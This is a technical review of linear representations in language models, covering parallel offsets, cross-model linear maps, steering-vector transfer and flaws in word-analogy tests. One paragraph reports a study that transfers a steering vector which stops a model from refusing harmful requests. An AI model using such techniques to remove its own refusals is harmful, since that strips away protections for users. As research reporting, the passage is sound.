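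For parallel offsets, the problem is worst when both tokens of a pair are impossible in a context. The true probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" after "Once upon a" would both be zero, so their ratio would be undefined. A trained model still assigns them some log-odds, and the offsets are exactly parallel only if these fit the same proportion as in every other context. The training text doesn't enforce that proportion, and this same freedom makes the shuffled models possible.

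### Models that share only some tokens

Marconato and colleagues conjecture that two models with different vocabularies may still be extended-linearly equivalent on the tokens they share, "under suitable conditions on the next-token probabilities". They don't give the conditions, but one sufficient condition is that the shared tokens have the same log-odds in both models after every text. Deleting the other tokens from each softmax then gives two ordinary models with the same vocabulary and the same predictions, so the existing theorem applies. The effective subspaces must then come from the shared tokens alone and may be smaller than the original ones.

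Real vocabularies can be far from meeting this condition, as in the earlier example where only the second vocabulary splits "luckiest" into "luck" and "iest". Suppose that after "She was the", the first model gives "luck" a probability of 0.0001 and "luckiest" 0.01. An equally good model with the second vocabulary would give "luck" 0.0101, which raises its log-odds over every unaffected token by 4.6. After "a stroke of", where "luckiest" is very unlikely, the log-odds of "luck" would hardly change. Because the discrepancy varies with context, log-odds can be proportional in one model but not in the other. It would be safer to compare parallels between words that are whole tokens in both vocabularies and don't begin any longer word that only one vocabulary splits.

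## Do separately trained models share parallel directions?

Separately trained language models share a lot of linear structure, but there is little direct evidence that they share parallel offsets. Researchers have fitted linear maps between models, compared distances between tokens, and used one model's steering vectors in another, often with success. None of the studies below tests whether two word pairs with parallel unembedding offsets in one model also have parallel offsets in another. Most study hidden vectors, which the theorems don't cover.

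### Early linear fits

Roeder and colleagues looked for evidence that their theorem holds in trained models. As an illustration, they trained two small word-prediction models with two-dimensional vectors on a large collection of English text. They used regression to find the matrix that best converted one model's vectors into the other's, then plotted the converted vectors over the originals.

Their larger test used the four sizes of GPT-2. For about 2,000 sentences, they collected the vectors at every token position in the last layer and three earlier layers. They reduced each model's vectors to the 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions with the most variance, because noise in the other directions can produce high correlations by chance. They then calculated the mean canonical correlation for each pair of models. On average, the last layer was much more similar across models than the earlier layers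 were. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer.

The experiment tests how well a linear map fits the embeddings f(x), not whether offsets are parallel. The score depends partly on the basis, because stretching a coordinate can move it into the top 16 directions, so two linearly equivalent models could score below 1. The exact theorem doesn't apply to these four models, which differ in their dimensions and predictions.

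### Do the distances between tokens match?

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared token vectors between models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. It took the same 20,000 tokens in each model, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, and correlated these similarities between models. Most of the correlations were high, although the models' vectors had different numbers of dimensions.

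In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate tables for input vectors and unembeddings, the unembeddings matched those of the rest of the family, but the input vectors didn't. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in several models with separate tables, a token's input vector and its unembedding are largely perpendicular. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) argues that when a model uses one table for both, the table comes to resemble an output matrix. That could explain why the input vectors of a large Llama don't match the shared table of a small one, but not why the input vectors of two large Llamas would differ.

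Gemma 2 was the exception among the families, and its models had low correlations with one another. They may still have the same parallels, because cosines depend on the basis and on any common shift of the unembeddings, so even two models with identical predictions could have a low correlation. Whitening helped Park and colleagues with an earlier Gemma model, and repeating this comparison with whitened, centred unembeddings would show whether the mismatch is just a difference of basis.

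A high correlation doesn't prove that the models share parallel directions either. Almost all of the roughly 200 million pairs among 20,000 tokens are unrelated words, so a few hundred offsets could point in different directions and barely change the correlation. Cosines also ignore the lengths of the unembeddings, which affect the direction of the offset between them.

A second measure in the same paper comes closer to testing offsets. Lee and colleagues approximated each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. Equal offsets are a relation of this kind, because they imply

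g(easiest) = g(easy) + g(luckiest) − g(lucky)

where the weights are 1, 1 and −1. Any linear map preserves an exact relation like this, even if it changes distances. Most tokens had similar weights in different models of the same family. But the method chose neighbours by distance, not by grammar or meaning, so it rarely tests the relations that interest us.

### Moving steering vectors between models

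A steering vector is often an offset between two averages, such as the average hidden vector for French text minus the average for English text. If a linear map converts one model's hidden vectors into another's, it should convert this offset too. Any constant term in the map cancels when we subtract the two averages.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps of this kind between hidden layers of a small and a large model from the same family. To test a map, they ran text through the first part of one model, converted the hidden vectors, and finished the computation in the other model. The table gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

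| Models | Small model | Large model | Start in small, finish in large | Start in large, finish in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models still predicted text fairly well, but all six did worse than either of the originals. The maps therefore preserved much of the information in the hidden vectors but lost some.

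Some directions transferred better than others. A linear probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on converted vectors from Pythia 160M as a probe trained on the larger model. In Gemma 2, Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors that made a model answer in another language. These worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few cases in between. They tended to work better for more common languages. Steering vectors that made a model follow formatting instructions transferred less well.

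Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used the same two sizes of Gemma 2. They fitted a map on ten million tokens of text and used it to transfer a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The transferred vector worked about as well as a native one, computed in the target model. The effects of transferred and native vectors were also highly correlated on most of the multiple-choice tasks tested. The paper's formula, as written, adds the map's constant term to the steering vector. That term should cancel, and adding it pushes every transferred vector in the same extra direction. Bello and colleagues note that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with linear maps and relied mainly on nonlinear ones.

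Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors with a map fitted on the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the originals, both on Llama 3's answers to questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and on the toxicity of GPT-2's text.

This success is surprising because the method maps steering vectors as if they were unembeddings, even though they are added to embedding-like vectors. A change of basis that multiplies unembeddings by B multiplies embeddings by B⁻ᵀ. For example, if B doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the steering vector (1, 1) should become (½, 2), but multiplying it by B gives (2, ½). The two maps agree, up to scale, only if B is a rotation or reflection with uniform rescaling. Either the maps between these models are close to this form, which would fit the matching cosines in GPT-2 and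 Llama 3, or steering still works when the direction is quite inaccurate.

All of these transfers were between models of the same family, with the same tokenizer and probably much of the same training text. The 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 were also both trained partly to imitate a larger model, so some of their similarity could come from that model.

### Do offsets between contexts match?

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) come closest to testing parallel offsets. They placed about 1,000 English words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept:", and in five others, such as one about the feelings the word evokes. For each word, they subtracted its hidden vector in the neutral prompt from its hidden vector in another prompt. The resulting offset is between two contexts for the same word, not between two words.

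When the prompt changed, different words moved in directions that were far from parallel. The direction with the most variance accounted for only 7% to 15% of the total variance in these offsets.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the same words move in similar directions in different models. They hid the offsets of 20% of the words in a target model. They predicted each hidden offset by averaging the target model's other offsets, giving more weight to words whose offsets in a source model, Qwen2.5-7B, were similar to the hidden word's. For example, if "grief" and "joy" moved in nearly the same direction in Qwen, the target model's offset for "joy" would count heavily in the prediction for "grief".

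The predictions were better than chance in Llama 3.1, Ministral 3 and Gemma 2, even after the researchers subtracted the average offset, which all words share. Shuffling the weights removed the effect. Similarities between offsets therefore carry over, at least in part, between model families with different tokenizers. But the test averages over hundreds of words, so it can succeed even when a particular parallel doesn't carry over. It also uses cosines in hidden layers, and the theorem doesn't imply that these should match.

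Among the models with available scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, higher-scoring models had offsets that more closely resembled those of the most capable model. The correlation was 0.78. The correlation with model size was only 0.31 and wasn't statistically significant. The paper acknowledges that the link with capability may instead reflect the quality of the training data.

### Models with no text or vocabulary in common

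In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) removed two of the main confounds by comparing small models each trained on a different language, with separate texts and separate vocabularies. An audit found that English made up at most 0.1% of the training text of the non-English models.

For each pair of languages, they took about 5,000 translated sentences and represented each sentence by a weighted average of its hidden vectors. They fitted three kinds of map on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. For each test sentence, they checked whether the mapped vector was closer, by cosine similarity, to its translation than to any other test sentence. These are the averages for the final layer:

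| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Rotation or reflection | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The more flexible maps had smaller errors but found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these maps reduce the error by stretching some directions more than others, which distorts the angles used to find translations. So the map with the smallest error may not be the best for comparing directions.

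The researchers also tested whether one model's vectors work in another. They ran the English model on a prompt about the capital of one country, rotated the hidden vectors for the country's name, and inserted them into another model as it processed a prompt about a different country. This made the first country's capital more likely in 66–85% of cases, depending on the language. Inserting the second model's own vectors did so in 76–98% of cases, and inserting random vectors did so in about half. The measure counts any increase in probability, although the paper describes the result as flipping the prediction. The success rates may also be somewhat too high because the researchers chose the layer at which to start the replacement separately for each language, partly by how well the rotation worked there.

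This is strong evidence that some of the similarity comes from language itself, or from the world it describes, and not just from shared text or tokens. These models had the same architecture, but the researchers also found weaker signs of the same alignment among five larger models from different research groups. They measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between sentences in one model with those in another and equals 1 if the two sets match up to scale. The average CKA was 0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

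Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that a few high-variance directions can dominate CKA and that large models can score highly by chance, so they also report results for shuffled sentences. Like cosine similarity, CKA changes when a change of basis stretches the vectors unevenly, so a low score doesn't refute the theorem.

The studies differ on which layers are most alike. Roeder and colleagues found the closest match in the last layer of GPT-2. For the two language pairs that Zhou and colleagues report in detail, a rotation worked best in the middle layers, and Hu and colleagues saw a modest drop in similarity near the end of the network. The studies used different measures and different models. The GPT-2 models share a vocabulary and predict similar text, which is close to what the theorem describes. Models with different vocabularies have to predict different tokens, so there is less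 reason to expect their final vectors to match.

### How accurate must a linear map be?

If a linear map converts one model's unembeddings into another's exactly, every parallel carries over. If the map is only approximate, the offset between two unembeddings contains the errors in both. How well a parallel survives then depends on the size of these errors relative to the offset, not to the spread of the whole vocabulary.

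Suppose a fitted map explains 99% of the variance in the second model's unembeddings. If an unembedding is typically at a distance of 1 from the average, the typical error is 0.1. With independent errors at the two ends, an offset is typically off by about 0.14. The table shows what happens to two offsets that are exactly parallel in the first model, assuming that the errors point in random directions in a space with many dimensions:

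| Length of each offset after mapping | Typical cosine similarity in the second model |
|---|---|
| 1.41 (typical of two unrelated words) | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |

Related words such as "easy" and "easiest" often have similar vectors, so the offset between them may be short. A map's close fit across the vocabulary can therefore be weak evidence that it preserves parallels between such offsets.

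The maps between monolingual models are much less accurate than this. If two sets of vectors are unrelated and equally spread out, the average squared distance between them is at least twice their variance. The error of 2.258 without a map therefore implies a variance of at most about 1.13, and the affine map leaves at least 39% of that variance unexplained. The map is accurate enough to pick out the right translation from about 1,000 sentences, but the direction of the offset between two typical sentences would be off by nearly 40 degrees.

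A fit can also look good because the map is flexible. With d input dimensions, a linear map can fit any d linearly independent vectors perfectly, whatever their targets. With n > d vectors, least squares still explains about d/n of the variance by chance. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on held-out vectors.

Bello and colleagues have one result that may be entirely due to chance. They compared sparse autoencoders for the two Gemma 2 models, each with a list of 16,384 feature vectors. They fitted a linear map from the larger model's list, with 3,584 dimensions, to the smaller model's, and report a total error of about 114 as strong evidence for a linear relation. If each feature vector has length 1, as is common for sparse autoencoders, the smaller model's whole list has a size of √16,384 = 128. A fit from unrelated random vectors would then leave an error of about

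128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

Random matrices gave much larger errors in the paper, but this comparison is fair only if those matrices had the same overall size. A chance-level fit would be unsurprising, because training doesn't match the 500th feature of one autoencoder to the 500th feature of the other. The steering results don't depend on this comparison.

### A direct test

To test the theorem of Marconato and colleagues more directly, researchers could compare the proportionality of log-odds with the parallelism of offsets, in several models and for individual pairs of words. The models should have the same tokenizer. Some should differ only in their random starting weights, like the two runs of Pythia-160M in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, and others should have different training text. The experiment could go as follows:

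1. Collect pairs of single-token words, including related pairs, such as adjectives and their superlatives, and random pairs of similar frequency.
2. In each model, record the log-odds of every pair in the same large set of contexts. There should be many more contexts than dimensions, and they should include some where the words are unlikely. Calculate the log-odds correlation of each two pairs.
3. Separately, take the offsets from each model's output matrix and measure how parallel they are, with both ordinary and whitened cosines.
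4. Check whether log-odds that are nearly proportional in one model predict nearly parallel offsets in the others.
5. Fit a linear map between the unembeddings of two models, leaving out the words in the test. Use it to predict the missing offsets, and report the error as a fraction of each offset's length.

The comparison in step 4 has to be between models. Within one model, some agreement follows from algebra, because the log-odds correlation is a kind of cosine between the two offsets.

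A useful control would be to apply a random change of basis to a copy of one model. The copy's log-odds correlations and whitened cosines should stay the same, while its ordinary cosines should change. If the whitened cosines also changed, the calculation would contain a mistake.

This experiment would show whether real models make similar enough predictions for the theorem to explain the parallels they share. It couldn't refute the theorem, which has a proof. If a parallel within the effective subspace holds in one model but not in another, the models' log-odds for those words must also differ in some contexts, which the experiment could find. But two models can share a parallel even when their predictions differ, because the log-odds only have to be proportional within each model. If models with very different predictions shared parallels just as often, something else would have to explain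 it, such as how training produces parallels.

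## What do word-vector analogies show, and do they depend on the basis?

Word-vector analogies show that the offsets between many related pairs of words are more parallel than expected by chance, especially when the relation is grammatical. The standard analogy test ("king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen") measures this poorly, because much of its score comes from related words being close together, and because a change of basis can alter its answers without altering any of the model's predictions. An analogy is sure to pass the test in every basis only if its two offsets are exactly equal.

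### From parallelograms to a benchmark

In 1973, the cognitive scientists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that the four terms of an analogy form a parallelogram in a space of concepts. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), Chen, Peterson and Griffiths credit word vectors with reviving this model. They compared the model with people's judgements of how similar two relations are, and found that it captured some relations better than others.

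Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig turned the parallelogram into a test in 2013. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?" Writing a, b and c for the words' vectors, the test has three steps:

1. Compute the target, t = b − a + c, which is the fourth corner of the parallelogram.
2. Remove the three input words from the list of possible answers.
3. Choose the remaining word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with t.

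In the toy model, "easy" is (1, 0), "easiest" is (1, 2) and "lucky" is (0, 1), so the target is (0, 3). "Luckiest", at (0, 2), has a cosine of 1 with the target and is the answer. But "lucky" also has a cosine of 1 with the target, so without the second step the two words would tie.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig took their vectors from a neural language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. With their best vectors, they answered 39.6% of the grammatical questions correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. A larger test followed in the same year, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. ACL's *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* lists early results for word2vec's two versions. CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours, scored 24% on meaning and 64% on grammar. Skip-gram, which predicts the neighbours from the word, scored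 55% on meaning.

### How much of the score comes from the offset?

If the vectors for "banana" and "bananas" are close together, the test may find "bananas" even without the offset. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured this with simpler methods that leave out part of the question, using skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia.

The full method answered 60% of the questions correctly. Choosing the word closest to b + c, without using a, gave about 31%, and choosing the nearest neighbour of c, without using a or b, gave about 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%.

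Linzen also reversed the questions. If an offset leads from countries to capitals, the same offset with its sign flipped should lead back, so the score should stay about the same. Instead, it fell by 11 percentage points on average. For US cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, which makes sense because a state has many cities. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, where each city has one country.

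When Linzen allowed the input words as answers, the search returned c 93% of the time and b 5%. As Linzen concedes, a person would also rule out the input words, but excluding them from the search gives no evidence about where the vectors are.

The full method still beat the simpler ones in every category, so these results don't show that the offsets are useless. The simpler methods did badly on superlatives, such as "easy" to "easiest". A high score for superlatives is therefore much better evidence of a shared offset than the high score for plurals, which is only weak evidence.

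Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test on the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. Accuracy fell as the distance between c and the correct answer grew. With GloVe vectors, the test was right about 59% of the time for inflections such as "strong" and "stronger", 26% for facts such as capitals, and 8% for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". (The paper prints these numbers as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, but they appear to be fractions.)

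Excluding the input words also makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. For "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the right answer is "white", which the test excludes.

### Why does the test return its own input?

Rogers and colleagues suggest that the test tends to return c because the offset b − a is usually too small to move c far. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, reply that this can't be the reason, because the offsets in their word2vec vectors are about as long as the word vectors. They conclude that the offsets point in directions that differ too much.

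We can work out how much is too much. Let u = b − a be the offset we add, and v = d − c the offset we need, where d is the correct answer. Suppose all the word vectors have length 1, as they do once we normalize them. The correct answer beats c if t·d is greater than t·c, which means

(c + u)·v > 0

Since c and d have length 1, c·v = c·d − 1 = −|v|²/2. The condition becomes

u·v > |v|²/2

Adding u to c must move us more than halfway from c to d. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine similarity must be greater than 0.5, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees.

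Real offsets rarely come this close. Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.295 for inflections, the highest of the four types of relation they tested. That is still high for 300-dimensional vectors, since the offsets between random words averaged 0.000. Offsets can therefore be far more parallel than chance and still fail the unrestricted test almost every time.

### Measuring the offsets directly

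A positive average cosine doesn't prove that the vectors encode a relation either. If the vectors for countries are all in one region of the space and those for capitals are all in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way. The offset from "France" to "Beijing" then fits the pattern about as well as the offset from "France" to "Paris".

Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the second words of each relation, so that "France" might go with "Beijing". Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, if we pick both at random. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the true offsets are always more parallel. These are the results for word2vec:

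| Type of relation | Example | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | student, students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derived words | mad, madness | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts | Athens, Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meanings | clean, dirty | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Shuffling the pairs removed most of the alignment for inflections but almost none of it for facts. Pairing the first words of one factual relation with the second words of another gave an average cosine of 0.260, higher than for the true pairs. Much of the test's success with capitals may therefore come from finding the right kind of word near c rather than from an offset that links each country to its own capital.

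The new score also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built partly from a database of general knowledge, scored 36% on the analogy test, compared with 69% for word2vec. But Numberbatch had a higher pairing consistency for inflections, at 0.924 compared with 0.851 for word2vec.

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) also concludes from this work that word vectors encode relations as directions, not just similarity, and that the analogy test isn't a useful way to measure this.

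### Equal offsets and the choice of basis

The test looks for d near b − a + c, so it assumes that the two offsets are equal, not just parallel. Suppose "lucky" is (1, 0), "luckiest" is (1, 1), and the offset from "easy" to "easiest" is (0, 5). The offsets are parallel, but the target is (1, 5), and its cosine with "luckiest" is only 0.83. An unrelated word at (1, 4) has a cosine of 0.999 with the target, so the test picks it instead. The theorems about parallel offsets would still apply to these two pairs, even though the analogy test fails on them.

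An analogy with exactly equal offsets always passes the cosine test, unless another word's vector points in exactly the same direction as the correct answer's. If d = b − a + c, multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix keeps the equation true, so the cosine between d and b − a + c is 1 in every basis.

With offsets that are only nearly equal, the answer can depend on the basis. Suppose the target is (1, 0, 0) and there are two candidates:

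| | First candidate | Second candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (1, 0.1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.2) | |
| Cosine with the target | 0.995 | 0.981 | First |
| Vector with the second axis stretched tenfold | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.2) | |
| Cosine with the target | 0.707 | 0.981 | Second |

The stretch doesn't move the target, and shrinking the second axis of the other set of vectors tenfold keeps every dot product the same.

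A change of basis can turn almost any word into the answer. Let e be the vector of any candidate not on the same line as t. As we shrink the direction e − t, leaving t and the other directions alone, e moves towards t and their cosine approaches 1. Every candidate outside the plane of e and t has a part that doesn't shrink, so its cosine with t stays below some number less than 1, and e eventually has the higher cosine. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, other words will rarely lie in that plane. An exact solution is an exception, because it equals t and so lies in every such plane.

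Adding the same vector to all of a language model's unembeddings can also change the answer. In the original version of the example, adding (−1, 0, 1) to every vector moves the target to (0, 0, 1) and the candidates to (0, 0.1, 1) and (0, 0, 1.2). The second candidate now has the higher cosine with the target, at 1. Searching by ordinary distance instead of cosine would solve this problem, since such a shift doesn't change the distances between vectors, but distances still depend on the basis.

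### The symmetry of word2vec

Word2vec doesn't have the freedom to shift its vectors, because it usually trains without a softmax. In skip-gram with negative sampling, each word w has a word vector r(w), and each word v also has a context vector s(v). The model sees pairs of words, some of them real neighbours from the text and others drawn at random. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as

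σ(r(w)·s(v)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training raises this probability for real pairs and lowers it for random ones. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that the result depends only on dot products. We can therefore multiply all the word vectors by any invertible matrix A and all the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ without changing the result, just as we can with the embeddings and unembeddings of a language model.

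By contrast, adding a vector c to every word vector changes the dot product by c·s(v). This change doesn't cancel, because word2vec computes a separate probability that each pair is real, instead of comparing words with one another as a softmax does. For example, if a pair's dot product rises from 0 to 2, its probability of being real rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

The predictions therefore fix the zero point of word2vec's vectors. If a word's vector is zero, the model predicts that every pair containing that word is equally likely to be real or random.

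Offsets have much the same meaning in both kinds of model. The dot product r(w)·s(v) is the log-odds that the pair (w, v) is real. If the context vectors span the space, the offset from "easy" to "easiest" equals the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when replacing "easy" with "easiest" changes these log-odds by the same amount as replacing "lucky" with "luckiest", for every context word. This condition is about which words appear together, and it doesn't depend on the basis.

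GloVe, the other well-known system, learns a bias for each word and each context word in addition to their vectors. Changing the biases can cancel the effect of adding the same vector to every word vector, so the zero point of GloVe's word vectors is arbitrary, as it is for unembeddings.

GloVe usually finishes by adding each word's two vectors together, which causes a further problem. A change of basis multiplies one vector by A and the other by A⁻ᵀ, so even exact parallels between the sums may not survive. Suppose one pair of words has the offset (1, 0) in the first set of vectors and (0, 1) in the second, while another pair has (0, 1) in the first and (1, 0) in the second. Both pairs' offsets sum to (1, 1). If A doubles the first coordinate, A⁻ᵀ halves it, and the sums become (2, 1) and (½, 1), which aren't parallel.

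### Equally good vectors with different scores

Researchers often use scores on word tests to decide which set of word vectors is better. Carrington, Bharath and Preston argue in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) that some of the differences in scores may come from an arbitrary choice among sets of vectors that fit the text equally well. The tests use cosines between word vectors, and a change of basis can alter those cosines without affecting the fit.

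In d dimensions, there are d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines. For 300-dimensional vectors, a common size, that is 45,149.

Carrington and colleagues demonstrated the problem on two tests of word similarity, which compare the cosines of word pairs with people's ratings. They stretched or shrank each of the 300 coordinates separately and searched for the scales that gave the best score. They also tried a fixed rule, which requires the word vectors to vary equally in every direction from the origin. This is whitening without first subtracting the average. The scores are rank correlations with the human ratings:

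| Vectors and test | As trained | With the fixed rule | With the best scales found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| word2vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| word2vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

With the vectors as trained, word2vec beats GloVe by 0.1 on the first test, but by almost nothing under the fixed rule. The last column shows how much the score can change while the fit to the text stays the same. It doesn't show that the new scales are better in general, because the researchers chose them using the test's own answers, which they warn about.

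However, training seems to favour coordinates in which cosines match people's judgements. When Carrington and colleagues applied 1,000 random stretches to GloVe's vectors, the original score was towards the top of the range. None of these experiments used analogies, but the analogy test relies on the same cosines.

A penalty on the lengths of both sets of vectors also fixes the cosines, as in the recommender systems, but it still allows rotations. These matter to Yrjänäinen and colleagues because they want to measure how uncertain each vector is. If every rotation of a solution is equally plausible, so is its mirror image through the origin, and each vector's average across the plausible solutions is zero.

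Their remedy is to fix d context vectors in advance at linearly independent values. They prove that this doesn't limit what the model can predict, and that the predictions then determine all the other vectors. The second result also requires the word vectors to span the space, which the paper doesn't state. If every word vector were zero, for example, the remaining context vectors could be anything. The spanning requirement is the same as the diversity condition, but without the pivot.

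Fixing some vectors makes the numbers from different runs comparable, but it doesn't determine which cosines are right, because we can fix the same d vectors at other values and get the same predictions with different cosines. When Yrjänäinen and colleagues compare whole models, they use the predicted probabilities for all pairs of words, which don't depend on the values chosen.

### Findings about the text and findings about the coordinates

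The table groups the main findings by whether they can change while the predictions stay the same. The shift in the last column leaves the predictions unchanged for a language model's unembeddings and for GloVe, but not for word2vec.

| Finding | Can a change of basis alter it? | Can a common shift alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two offsets are exactly equal or parallel | No | No |
| The test's answer when the offsets are only nearly equal | Yes | Yes |
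| The nearest neighbour of a word, by cosine | Yes | Yes |
| The average cosine of a relation's offsets | Yes | No |
| Pairing consistency | Yes | No |

The first row assumes that the vectors span the space, and it applies to word vectors and context vectors separately, not to GloVe's sums.

Pairing consistency depends heavily on the basis. If the 100 words in 50 pairs have linearly independent vectors, which is possible in 300 dimensions, some invertible matrix makes all 50 offsets almost exactly parallel. Such a matrix exists even if the words are paired at random. A high score is therefore not evidence that the pairs share a relation if we chose the basis to produce that score.

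Fournier and colleagues used vectors that others had already trained without any information about the word pairs. Their scores are therefore good evidence that training on text produces aligned offsets in the coordinates it arrives at, but they don't show that every equally good set of vectors has aligned offsets. Whitening the vectors before scoring would give scores that don't depend on the basis.

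We could also run the analogy test on predictions alone. For a language model, we would choose the word d that minimizes the average, over many contexts x, of

(log [p(d|x) / p(c|x)] − log [p(b|x) / p(a|x)])²

This is zero in every context if and only if the two offsets are equal within N. Like the log-odds correlation, it depends on the predictions and the sampled contexts, but not on the basis. For word2vec, we could replace the log-probabilities with dot products and average over context words. Nearly equal offsets may differ too much here as well, so the input word c might still often rank first, and we would have to report how often it did.

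### Vector arithmetic inside a transformer

Transformers can also use a kind of vector arithmetic as they compute an answer. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied this mainly in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part that processes each position separately, and both add their output to the hidden vector.

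The researchers multiplied the hidden vector by the output matrix after each layer to see which token scored highest. They gave the model one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. The top token was "Poland" for several layers. In this case, the feed-forward part of layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw".

The researchers saved the added vector and used it in a text unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Normally the model would continue the pattern with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of the last six or so layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top token. They did the same for capital letters and the past tense, each time with a vector from a single example.

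| Task | Correct answer became the top token | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

Even when the answer didn't rank first, it usually moved up. Capitals, for example, rose from about 10th place to 3rd. Subtracting the upper-case vector also made words lower case, as we would expect if it worked like an offset. In the larger model GPT-J, the method worked well for upper case but only weakly for the other two tasks.

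Merullo and colleagues conclude that models use this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, which are also the ones that static word vectors handle best. The evidence for this is weaker, because for six further relations they checked only whether the input word became the model's top prediction before the answer did, and didn't insert any vectors. The three relations that weren't one-to-one, such as country to language, showed no sign of this pattern. But the results for noun plurals, which are one-to-one, were mostly negative too.

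The experiment would give the same result if we rewrote the hidden vectors in a new basis and adjusted all the weights to match, because it doesn't rely on cosines. However, the saved vectors come from this network's hidden layers, and a different network could make the same predictions without those vectors.

The result also doesn't show that the unembedding offsets are parallel. If we ignore normalization and the remaining attention layers, adding a vector z to the hidden vector raises the log-odds of "Beijing" over "China" by z·(g(Beijing) − g(China)). For z to work on every country, it needs a large positive dot product with each country's offset, which is a much weaker condition than the offsets being parallel. For example, if two of the offsets were (1, 5) and (1, −5), adding z = (10, 0) would raise both log-odds by 10, although the cosine between the offsets is −0.92.

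The saved vector may then mostly mean "name a capital city", while the hidden vector for "China" already makes Beijing more likely than other capitals. Fournier and colleagues found the same ambiguity in static vectors. Some of the errors fit this explanation. For Armenia, for instance, the model answered "Vienna", the capital of another country. A test with shuffled pairs could help here too, by measuring how much the saved vector raises the right capital compared with the others.

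The tests of affine maps described earlier suggest that GPT-J encodes some relations between word forms by multiplication instead of addition. That could explain why adding a fixed vector helped so little with the past tense there.

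## Why do related word pairs become parallel in training?

The theorems show that models with the same predictions share their parallels, but they don't explain where parallels come from. If related pairs had unrelated log-odds, the theorems would still hold, but none of these models would have parallels between those pairs. Marconato and colleagues study why linear properties are so common across models and leave the origins of these properties to other work.

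Related pairs have nearly proportional log-odds, probably because in text a feature such as gender changes how often other words appear nearby by about the same factor for many different words. By Lemma 8, exact proportionality would make the pairs' offsets parallel within N. The vectors also look parallel in the coordinates that training produces, even though a different basis or large components outside N could hide the parallels without changing any prediction. Gradient descent, the usual training method, probably accounts for much of this, but the proofs cover only simplified models.

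### From word counts to equal offsets

The oldest explanations concern word2vec, which learns only from how often words appear near each other. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words compares this with chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of finding the two words close together. The PMI is 0 if this happens exactly as often as expected by chance and positive if it happens more often.

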